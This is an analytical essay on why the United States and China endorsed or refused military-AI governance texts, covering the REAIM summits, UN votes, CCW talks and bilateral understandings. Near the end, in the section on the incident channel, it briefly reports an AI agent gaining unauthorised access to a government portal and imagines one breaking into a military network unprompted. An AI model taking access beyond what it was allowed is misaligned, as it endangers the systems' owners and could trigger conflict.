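The first REAIM summit met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) has 25 points and does not ban any weapon. Most of the points only ask governments to recognise something or invite them to act. The firmest is a promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using military AI. The Call to Action also stresses human oversight and the need for personnel to understand the limits of the systems they use. It warns that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing.

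The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 endorsers, including the United States and China. Some later reports wrongly leave out China. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrote for Reuters that China was not among the roughly 60 endorsers at either of the first two summits, which is true only of the second. Lee's earlier Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, correctly counted China among the 2023 endorsers, as did Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, which noted that Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council missing. The error matters here because it leaves out the clearest case of China endorsing a declaration on military AI.

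China's endorsement committed it to very little. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the listed countries "underline the need" to put responsible use of AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported human rights experts' complaints that the text failed to address concerns such as AI-guided drones. China endorsed the text even though it also recommended working through the UN.

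### China's refusal in Seoul

The second summit met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Of the 96 countries that took part, 61 endorsed the Blueprint for Action, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The United States endorsed it, but China, which sent a delegation, did not.

The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is more specific than the Call to Action. It lists uses that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and software that supports combat decisions, which would cover a language model that ranks buildings for a targeting staff. It also calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human control over the use of force, and encourages legal reviews. But endorsers "commit" to something in only three of its 20 points, and all three commitments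 are to more discussion or to cooperation on building skills and knowledge.

The addition that drew most attention was about nuclear weapons. Point 5 says it is "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about their use. The word "informing" extends this to the analysis behind a decision. If an early-warning centre uses AI to assess whether a radar signal is a missile, and a president relies on that assessment when deciding whether to retaliate, the clause calls for human control over the analysis as well as the decision. The United States gave up little by endorsing this, because its own nuclear policy already contained a similar commitment.

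Beijing did not say why it did not endorse the Blueprint. Fortune reported that China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The next day, a journalist from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked the foreign ministry for details of China's attendance but did not mention the Blueprint. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China had explained its principles of AI governance at the summit, that other parties had recognised them, and that China would remain "open and constructive" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024).

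Ma Shengkun, who led the Chinese delegation, had told the summit that major powers in particular should be prudent, respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race. Ma also encouraged risk assessment and personnel training, both of which fit the Blueprint well. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, accused Reuters and other foreign outlets of hyping the refusal but gave no reason for it.

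Everything else about China's motives is inference. APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, on several possible reasons. China may have feared that a nuclear commitment would bring pressure to reveal more about its nuclear command and communications systems. It may also have wanted to protest American controls on advanced chips, or to avoid supporting a mostly Western-led event and a principle that Russia opposes. Zhao thought the Blueprint's other commitments might also have worried China, and said it was hard to tell whether the nuclear clause was the main reason. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any agreement it did not help to shape.

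Some of these explanations also applied in 2023, when China endorsed the Call to Action. The Netherlands is an American ally too, and Washington had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, though it tightened the controls a year later. So a general dislike of Western-led agreements can't explain why China endorsed one REAIM text and refused the next. The main changes in the second text were the nuclear clause, the more detailed recommendations, and a passage acknowledging the American Political Declaration, which China had not joined.

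The nuclear clause may have kept China from endorsing the Blueprint. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* noted that the White House had previously said China refused to make such a commitment. But China did not reject the principle altogether, since Xi reached an understanding with Biden two months after Seoul. That understanding covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Blueprint also covers the actions that inform it. China may have objected to this wider scope, or preferred to make the promise to one rival rather than at a summit.

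If the nuclear clause was the obstacle, China would have needed an exemption only for its nuclear forces, which is much narrower than a military carve-out. The next summit's text did not mention nuclear weapons, so it provided a rough test of this explanation.

### Neither power endorsed the 2026 text

The third summit met in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee reported that 85 countries attended and 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action on the last day. More joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing countries. Neither the United States nor China is on the list.

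The Pathways document from REAIM focuses on putting the earlier principles into practice. In 28 points, it recommends that governments test systems for defined uses, train operators before they use a system on operations, keep records that let investigators trace what went wrong, conduct legal reviews, and appoint a national official to coordinate this work. It also states that decision-support software should not replace human judgement.

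The drafters also qualified the recommendations most likely to expose secrets. Governments would share information about their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and would explore visits to facilities only where these were feasible and also consistent with national security. Each government would presumably judge for itself what its security allowed, much as it would under the national security exception in the Council of Europe's convention. Even with these qualifications, neither the United States nor China endorsed the document.

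Leaving out the nuclear clause did not bring China back either. This makes it less likely that the clause was China's only objection in Seoul, although the test is imperfect because 17 months had passed and other parts of the text had become more detailed. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explanation is too general, since the United States is nuclear-armed and had endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear clause.

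China again gave no public reason for refusing. According to a ministry readout translated by Geopolitechs, the head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, mostly restated positions from China's earlier papers, such as human control of weapons and governance based on broad consensus. Li also said China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces while maintaining "policy transparency". Li organised these points under five principles, including prudence and multilateralism. Mao had listed the same five in 2024, and they also appear in the Chinese government's submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. The speech therefore gives little indication of what China thought of this particular text.

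Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, gave reasons that Li had not. According to Geopolitechs' summary of the article, Jin thought that China found "responsible use" too vague, that it feared the framework would entrench Western dominance, and that it wanted to stay free to develop military AI while it was catching up. Jin also argued that neither power saw much value in a text with so little binding force. These reasons are in tension, because a text that binds nobody would take away little of China's freedom. China's own papers are also vague about human control.

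The United States does not appear to have explained itself publicly, and Waldersee's report contains no explanation. Jin theorized that Washington wants to protect its lead in military AI and prefers to make rules with its allies. The first part is plausible, but the second fits A Coruña badly. More than half of the 45 endorsers are US treaty allies and China did not endorse, so the group was close to the kind Jin thought Washington preferred.

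The effort of complying is also a weak explanation for the American refusal, because the framework under NSM-25, still in force at the time, already required similar precautions for high-impact uses of AI. The administration may have disliked the text because it resembled those rules. When Trump replaced NSM-25 four months later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticized the memorandum for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". That explanation is inferred from a later document about domestic policy, though, and American officials may have had other reasons in February.

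Disengagement from the summits may explain US and Chinese participation better than any particular clause does. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn write that both countries sent substantially smaller delegations to Spain than to South Korea, and they describe the United States as stepping back from leadership on these issues. A government that sends fewer people has probably given the talks lower priority before seeing the final wording.

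Relations between the United States and Europe were also bad. RSIS cites fears that Washington might annex Greenland, a Danish territory, and disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. Several attendees told Reuters that these tensions made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn likewise thought that governments unsure of their standing with Washington would avoid statements that the great powers might oppose.

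The lists of endorsers partly support this. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, endorsed the Call to Action but not the Pathways document. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the Pathways document, as did Denmark. The tension helps explain why fewer countries joined, but it is weaker evidence about why the United States did not.

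Some governments may also have found the text too concrete. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

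### The American Political Declaration

The United States had already tried to write rules for military AI outside the summits' joint texts. It unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at The Hague in February 2023 and released an updated version that November. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain the declaration measure by measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

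The declaration has ten measures. Under the first, governments should make sure their armed forces adopt the others. Governments should also take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within the law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and minimise unintended bias. Personnel should take appropriate care and receive enough training to avoid trusting a system too readily. Systems should have well-defined uses, undergo rigorous testing throughout their life cycles, and be built in ways that a country's own defence staff can audit. The last measure is to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

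The declaration covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks include in its scope software that supports decisions, intelligence analysis and payroll, which American domestic policy normally treats as civilian. The declaration would therefore cover a language model used by targeting staff, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not.

The declaration asked little of the United States. Steene and Jenks illustrate the oversight measure with reviews that Directive 3000.09 already required, and trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's own ethical principles. They say the measure on auditing does not require a government to let outsiders examine its systems. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but they decide what is appropriate. The declaration shows that Washington would promote international standards covering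 its own armed forces and others' when those standards closely followed its existing policy and nobody else could check compliance.

The US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 45 less than two weeks later, according to Wang in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reported that it had 54 by March 2024, and that the State Department hosted a meeting where three working groups were planned. The November 2023 text does not mention nuclear weapons. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) wanted the United States to do more on human control of nuclear weapons and to engage more countries.

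China never joined. Analysts quoted by Wang thought it was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. Most of the measures fit China's 2021 position paper, which also asked for weapons that humans could suspend, so the substance alone probably doesn't explain China's absence. The promise to release information may have been unwelcome, though, because the PLA publishes little about its AI rules. American authorship may also have mattered, since joining would have meant endorsing standards that Washington had largely taken from its own policies.

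The declaration's standing is now unclear. The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly withdrawn from it, but a government can abandon a voluntary declaration by no longer promoting it. NSM-25, which directed the State Department to draw on the declaration, is no longer in force. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn described work to help other countries build their capacity as "previously done" under the declaration, and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. American support for the declaration in 2023 is therefore poor evidence of what the present administration would accept.

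### Endorsing one text and refusing the next

The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, which is about military AI and has no military carve-out. So if voluntary declarations count as agreements, it is false that the two countries join only AI agreements that have one.

China endorsed the Call to Action and refused the Blueprint, while the United States endorsed the Blueprint and refused the Pathways document. All three texts cover military AI, so that coverage alone can't explain why either government endorsed one and refused the next. For the United States, the most obvious difference is the change of administration. The Biden administration endorsed both REAIM texts issued during its term, including the one with the nuclear clause, and the Trump administration refused a text without that clause. China had the same leader throughout, so its change of position must have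 another cause.

As the texts became more specific, the number of the two powers endorsing them fell from two to one to none, which is some evidence that both insist on carve-outs. That explanation fits China fairly well, because China endorsed only the least demanding of these texts. It fits the United States less well, because the Biden administration promoted a declaration with more precise measures than the Call to Action. But that declaration mostly described what the Pentagon already did, so neither country's record shows that it would accept military rules that changed its behaviour.

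The refusals also don't show that either government rejects the main principles. In November 2026, nine months after both governments stayed out of the Pathways document, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). There is no public sign that either government offered to endorse a REAIM text in return for a military exemption.

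## United Nations votes and talks on military AI

A recorded vote in the UN General Assembly usually shows a government's position, whereas a government can decline a summit declaration without comment, as the United States and China did in A Coruña. Since 2023 the Assembly has voted on general resolutions about military AI, a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, and resolutions about autonomous weapons. All of them concern armed forces, and none has a general military carve-out.

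| Text | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Did not oppose or abstain | Abstained |
| Military AI (resolution 79/239), December 2024 | Adopted by vote | Co-sponsored, voted in favour | Not among the draft's sponsors |
| AI in nuclear command, October 2025 | 115–8–44 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI (resolution 80/58), November 2025 | 163–5–5 | Against | In favour |
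| Autonomous weapons (resolution 80/57), November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Against | Abstained |

The 2025 figures are First Committee votes, which the United Nations published by country. The full Assembly adopted all three texts by similar margins that December.

### Two similar resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, led the work on both general resolutions. The UN General Assembly's draft of October 2024 had 22 sponsors, including the United States but not China. It affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI, and it requested that the secretary-general collect governments' views in a report. It covered systems that support military operations as well as weapons, so it would cover a language model that ranks buildings for a targeting staff. It prohibited nothing, and four of its nine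 numbered paragraphs only encouraged governments or UN bodies to act, so the United States gave up very little by sponsoring it.

The first sign of a change in Washington was the absence of a US reply from the secretary-general's report. The United States had sponsored the request for the report, which the UN General Assembly published in June 2025 with replies from 31 governments, including China, Russia and Israel. Replies were due by 11 April, less than three months after Trump took office. The UN promised to post late replies on its website, so the missing reply is only weak evidence that the United States had lost interest.

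The Netherlands and South Korea brought the resolution back that autumn, with three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026 as the main addition. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), the Dutch delegate described a gradual approach and said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". The First Committee approved the text on 6 November. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against it, while China and nearly all US allies voted in favour. Britain, France and Japan were among the co-sponsors, so governments with advanced armed forces evidently saw little danger in it.

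Members of the First Committee can ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs before the committee votes on a whole text. A state can then reject a paragraph and still support the resolution. The committee held 14 such votes on this text. China voted in favour every time, while the United States voted in favour once, abstained five times and voted against eight times.

Those votes suggest that the Geneva talks were not the only reason for the American reversal. The United States voted against the paragraph that set up the talks, but it also voted against three paragraphs carried over from the resolution it had co-sponsored a year earlier. It cast the only vote against one of these, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI; even Russia abstained. If the talks had been the only problem, the United States could have opposed the paragraph on them and supported the ones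 it had already accepted.

The United States supported only one paragraph, which encouraged national, regional and global efforts on military AI. Russia's delegate complained that the paragraph promoted regional formats, especially the REAIM summits. The American support for it fits the official US explanation, in which the United States objected to the UN's role and welcomed talks elsewhere.

### The American objection to the UN

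The United States said in its *Explanation of vote* that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned that the resolution could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters". It argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The United States called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI and pointed out that its military was the first to publish a policy on autonomous weapons.

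The resolution gave the UN no control over any army, so the objection was mainly to what might follow. The sponsors had given some grounds for this worry by proposing a step-by-step process with no agreed end. A government that wants no UN rules on AI has some reason to stop such a process before other countries have invested in it.

The mention of warfighters is the closest the United States has come to citing military coverage as a reason for refusing an AI text. But the first objection applied to all AI, and the administration acted on it three months later when it voted against appointing the UN's civilian-only panel. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American position to Trump's wish to win a race for global dominance in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would hold back their models. Both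 concerns would remain even if a resolution exempted armed forces.

The timing gives the claim about carve-outs some support. The Trump administration joined the consensus on the civilian panel in August 2025 but opposed the resolution on military AI in November, and only the first text had a military carve-out. By February, however, the administration had turned against the civilian panel too, so the carve-out at most helped delay American opposition briefly.

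Hostility to the UN is a better explanation, though it is also incomplete. In the same explanation of vote, the United States said it was pleased to join the consensus on a resolution about UN talks on information technology security, which were to continue in a new permanent forum. Cyber operations are very important to armed forces, so American diplomats were evidently willing to discuss at least one sensitive military subject at the UN. They set conditions, including limits on cost, and objected to references to gender and the UN's development goals. One important difference is that the new forum works by consensus, according to Cuba's delegate, so the United States can block its decisions.

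The United States' stated preference for talks outside the UN is also hard to take at face value. Three months after expressing it, the United States declined to endorse the text of the REAIM summit in A Coruña, which was held outside the UN. It may have meant talks with a few chosen partners, or it may have been looking for a polite way to refuse.

The administration also opposed UN disarmament texts unrelated to AI. On 31 October 2025 it cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States signed in 1996. Its opposition to the military AI resolution therefore probably came partly from a wider change in how it treated disarmament texts.

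The two resolutions are unusually good evidence because they covered the same subject in much the same wording. The United States co-sponsored the 2024 resolution on military AI, which counts against the idea that it never accepts one. It opposed the 2025 resolution, but military coverage alone can't explain the change because both resolutions covered military AI. The most important difference between 2024 and 2025 was the change of US administration.

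American sponsorship in 2024 doesn't show that the Biden administration would have accepted binding limits, however.

### China's vote in favour

China supported the 2025 resolution, although it had refused to endorse the similar REAIM Blueprint for Action 14 months earlier. Both texts promote "responsible" military use of AI, and South Korea co-sponsored the resolution and hosted the summit that produced the Blueprint.

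Other governments that dislike that phrase voted differently from China. Russia's delegate said the resolution promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the risks of military AI. Iran's delegate called "responsible application" ambiguous and selective, and said it was too early to claim that existing law fully applied. China may share some of these doubts, but it voted for the whole resolution and for every paragraph put to a separate vote.

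China's preference for the UN probably explains much of the difference. In its papers, China asks for universal rules and rejects rules made by groups of countries, and every UN member could vote on this resolution. It was also less specific than the Blueprint.

China did not explain this vote, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). It voted in favor but did not co-sponsor the resolution, so its support was not especially strong. It did explain its abstentions on the texts about nuclear command and autonomous weapons.

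### The June 2026 exchange in Geneva

The talks that the United States had voted against took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States and some other countries did not attend.

The participants discussed technology that American forces were already using in war, such as the Maven Smart System, which had helped identify targets in Iran during air strikes between February and April. Many participants worried that such systems leave officers less time to think and increase the danger of civilian deaths and unintended escalation.

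Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanging information, including a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions about killing people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the meeting reached no consensus. Most participants agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador proposed that governments think about next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. Klare does not mention what China did at the meeting.

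The United States did not attend the meeting, but there was no agreement to sign or reject, so its absence doesn't show which terms it might accept. Its absence also left nobody to defend the American use of AI in Iran or to argue for the precautions that American commanders already take.

### The resolution on nuclear command

Mexico led a narrower resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the resolution demands continued "human control and oversight" of these systems until countries eliminate all nuclear weapons. The First Committee approved it on 31 October 2025. The United States voted against it and China abstained.

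The United States already had its own rule on human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, in the framework under NSM-25. The Biden administration had also endorsed the nuclear clause in the Seoul Blueprint.

But the resolution covered more than decisions to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a navy installs software that chooses the best radio channel for routine messages to a missile submarine. The software has no part in a president's decision, so the American rule would probably not apply to it. The resolution might, because it covers communications systems as a whole. The resolution also refers to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear-armed states are often reluctant to see in new texts.

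Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against this text on nuclear weapons, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The vote is better evidence for a nuclear exemption than for a general military carve-out, because Britain and France were willing to discuss their armed forces' use of AI. They co-sponsored the general resolution on military AI that the committee approved six days later.

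Their votes also mean the change of president does not fully explain the American position on this text. A different administration might also have voted against it, or abstained as China did. China's abstention fits its narrower understanding with Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Autonomous weapons in the General Assembly

In 2023, Austria introduced the first of the resolutions on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly adopted it that December with four votes against and 11 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China among the states that abstained and does not list the United States as abstaining or voting against.

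The 2024 resolution called for talks in New York that all UN members could attend, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). This added a second forum to the CCW talks in Geneva, which are held under a treaty that some countries have not joined. Russia later complained that the New York meeting had attracted a limited number of states, which repeated well-known positions.

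In a 2025 resolution, the sponsors asked the experts working under the CCW to complete the elements of a possible agreement. The United States voted against the resolution but supported seven of the 11 paragraphs that members put to separate votes. China again abstained on the resolution, and it also abstained on all 11 paragraphs.

The American position on autonomous weapons therefore seems to have hardened between 2023 and 2025, as it did on military AI in general. The comparison is less useful for autonomous weapons, though, because the sponsors were asking for more by 2025. The same administration that accepted a first discussion might have opposed a text that pushed for an agreement.

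China may have abstained because it objected to the Assembly's growing role. Its 2025 paper to the CCW's members called that convention the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons. It may also have wanted to avoid supporting an agreement before governments had decided which weapons it would cover. The abstentions therefore don't show that China refuses to discuss these weapons.

Support among other countries has changed little. The full Assembly's 2024 resolution received 166 votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and its 2025 resolution received 164. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2024 and 2026 totals do not show how the two powers voted, but the 2025 resolution passed even though the United States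 opposed it and China abstained.

### The consensus rule in the CCW talks

Either power could have stopped a similar proposal under the CCW, whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch wrote in December 2024 that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

The United States resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons before Trump returned to office. Under Biden, it opposed a binding treaty in Geneva while sponsoring a resolution on military AI in New York. The reversal in 2025 was mostly in its attitude to nonbinding texts and discussions.

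Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the CCW. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, but neither the United States nor China has joined either. Negotiating under the CCW is slower and gives reluctant governments more power, but it also gives the major military powers more reason to take part. Researchers have studied the same trade-off between stricter terms and wider participation in environmental agreements.

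The CCW group has been working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as the talks continue. The draft sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether that agreement would be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots reported in 2025 that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. The group's mandate was due to end in 2026, so the convention's review conference that November had to decide what would come next.

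The conference nearly ended without a decision. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the next mandate was still unresolved. A day later, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The decision leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding, which helps explain why some reports called it progress and others a failure.

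### What each power wanted from the CCW

The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement on autonomous weapons in a forum that meets at the UN in Geneva. Such an agreement would have to cover armed forces, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to discuss military AI.

They may have proposed it mainly to delay stricter rules. Five years after the conference is November 2031, more than two years after Trump's term ends, so the present administration might never have had to accept the result. A later government could also have ignored the agreement, since it would not have been binding. But a government that wanted only to prevent any agreement could have used the consensus rule to block further work.

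The consensus rule may also explain why the United States took part in these talks and stayed away from the June exchange. It can block any decision in the CCW, as in the new UN forum on information technology, but not in the General Assembly, where it lost the vote on military AI by 163 to 5. Unlike a military carve-out, a veto leaves the armed forces within the scope of the negotiation but lets a government block any rule it finds too strict.

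China seems to have been more open to a binding result. It was reportedly among the states open to a new protocol at the conference, which would bind the countries that accepted it. This looks like a clearer commitment than its abstentions in the Assembly, but it would mean little if the protocol contained only the narrow ban China suggested in 2022.

The experts' work over the next two years should make China's position easier to judge. To draft any rules, they will have to decide which weapons to cover. China will have to accept a broader definition, insist on its narrow one, or use the consensus rule to block the text.

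## What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other on military AI

Biden and Xi reached an understanding about military AI in Lima in 2024, and an American official says that Trump and Xi reached another in Shenzhen in 2026. When the two governments talk only to each other, American objections to the UN's role in AI and Chinese objections to rules made by groups of countries don't apply, and neither government can be outvoted. If they had still refused to discuss military AI, the subject itself would have been the most likely reason.

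### The Lima understanding on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries. China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months beforehand.

Both governments included the principle in their published accounts of the meeting. The White House added that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government was agreeing to something close to its own policy. China had called for much the same approach to military AI a year earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative, and the sentence on nuclear weapons matched a rule Biden had just set for American agencies.

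China had declined to endorse the broader nuclear clause at the Seoul summit two months earlier. Washington had not relaxed its export controls on advanced chips since then, so protest against those controls can't fully explain China's refusal.

In Lima, the two powers accepted a commitment that concerns only military AI, which counts against the claim that they join AI agreements only when military uses are carved out. Defenders of that claim can reasonably reply that two matching press statements are not an agreement, but this limits the claim to formal texts.

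They can also point out that the two governments gave up very little by making the commitment. Neither had publicly shown any sign of wanting a computer to decide on nuclear war, and leaders have a personal reason to keep that decision, since handing it to a machine would reduce their power.

Neither side can check that the other is keeping the promise. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program would give the order to launch. To find that out, inspectors would have to examine command systems that both countries guard closely. Without such inspections, a breach might become visible only after a launch.

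The understanding also had little diplomatic follow-up. The two governments' first official AI dialogue, in May 2024, had produced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then let more than two years pass.

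### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials hosted the first round that September under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

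Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's official list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describes both in almost the same words but calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

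Neither government's description of the dialogue or the channel mentions armed forces, even to exclude them. The two arrangements therefore do not address military AI, and neither do the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.

Several signs suggest that officials had civilian AI mainly in mind. The first round was part of trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the American official who worked most visibly on the channel. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders wanted to use their AI dialogue to prevent "misuse and abuse" of the technology, a phrase that fits criminals and careless companies better than armies.

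But "risks" is a broad word, and the channel's scope is even less clear. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Some of the most worrying incidents would be hard to label as civilian or military. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com. If a similar agent run by an American company broke into a PLA network without being told to, Chinese officers would see an intrusion from American servers and might take it for an attack. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if the channel covered incidents that involve armed forces. In such a case, a military carve-out would remove much of the channel's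 value to both countries.

China said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November 2026, and the White House said it would happen by November. No public report of a November round had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, but the two governments had announced a separate exchange between officials. The officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have postponed the round.

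The dialogue would produce little even if it met on time. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders finished their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what the two sides discuss. The agreement between the United States and China to talk without an express military exemption is therefore weak evidence that they would accept obligations without one.

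*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), recommends limiting the talks to a technical exchange rather than an arms-control-style negotiation. The exchange would cover cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. The excluded topics are largely disputes about who gets the technology, so the exemption that keeps the two countries talking may have more to do with trade than with military activity.

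### The memorandum on military crises

During the same visit, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China listed this agreement separately, after the eight results that included the AI dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the Chinese statement gave few details.

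The published descriptions of the memorandum don't mention AI, but it could apply to accidents that AI causes. If an uncrewed Chinese vessel rammed an American ship, each navy would want to know at once whether anyone had ordered it. A general rule on crisis communication would cover the collision whether the cause was software, a broken rudder or a sailor's mistake.

Such a memorandum would help the two militaries manage the consequences of military AI without limiting what they build. It would also give them a reason to leave military matters out of the AI dialogue, because officers could discuss them separately. The UN similarly separates its civilian and military talks. If the AI dialogue turns out to be civilian, the reason could equally be this separation or a refusal to discuss military AI.

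### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, according to Lawder and Chiacu, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

The other accounts of the meeting are vaguer. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Read literally, his call includes military AI, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two leaders.

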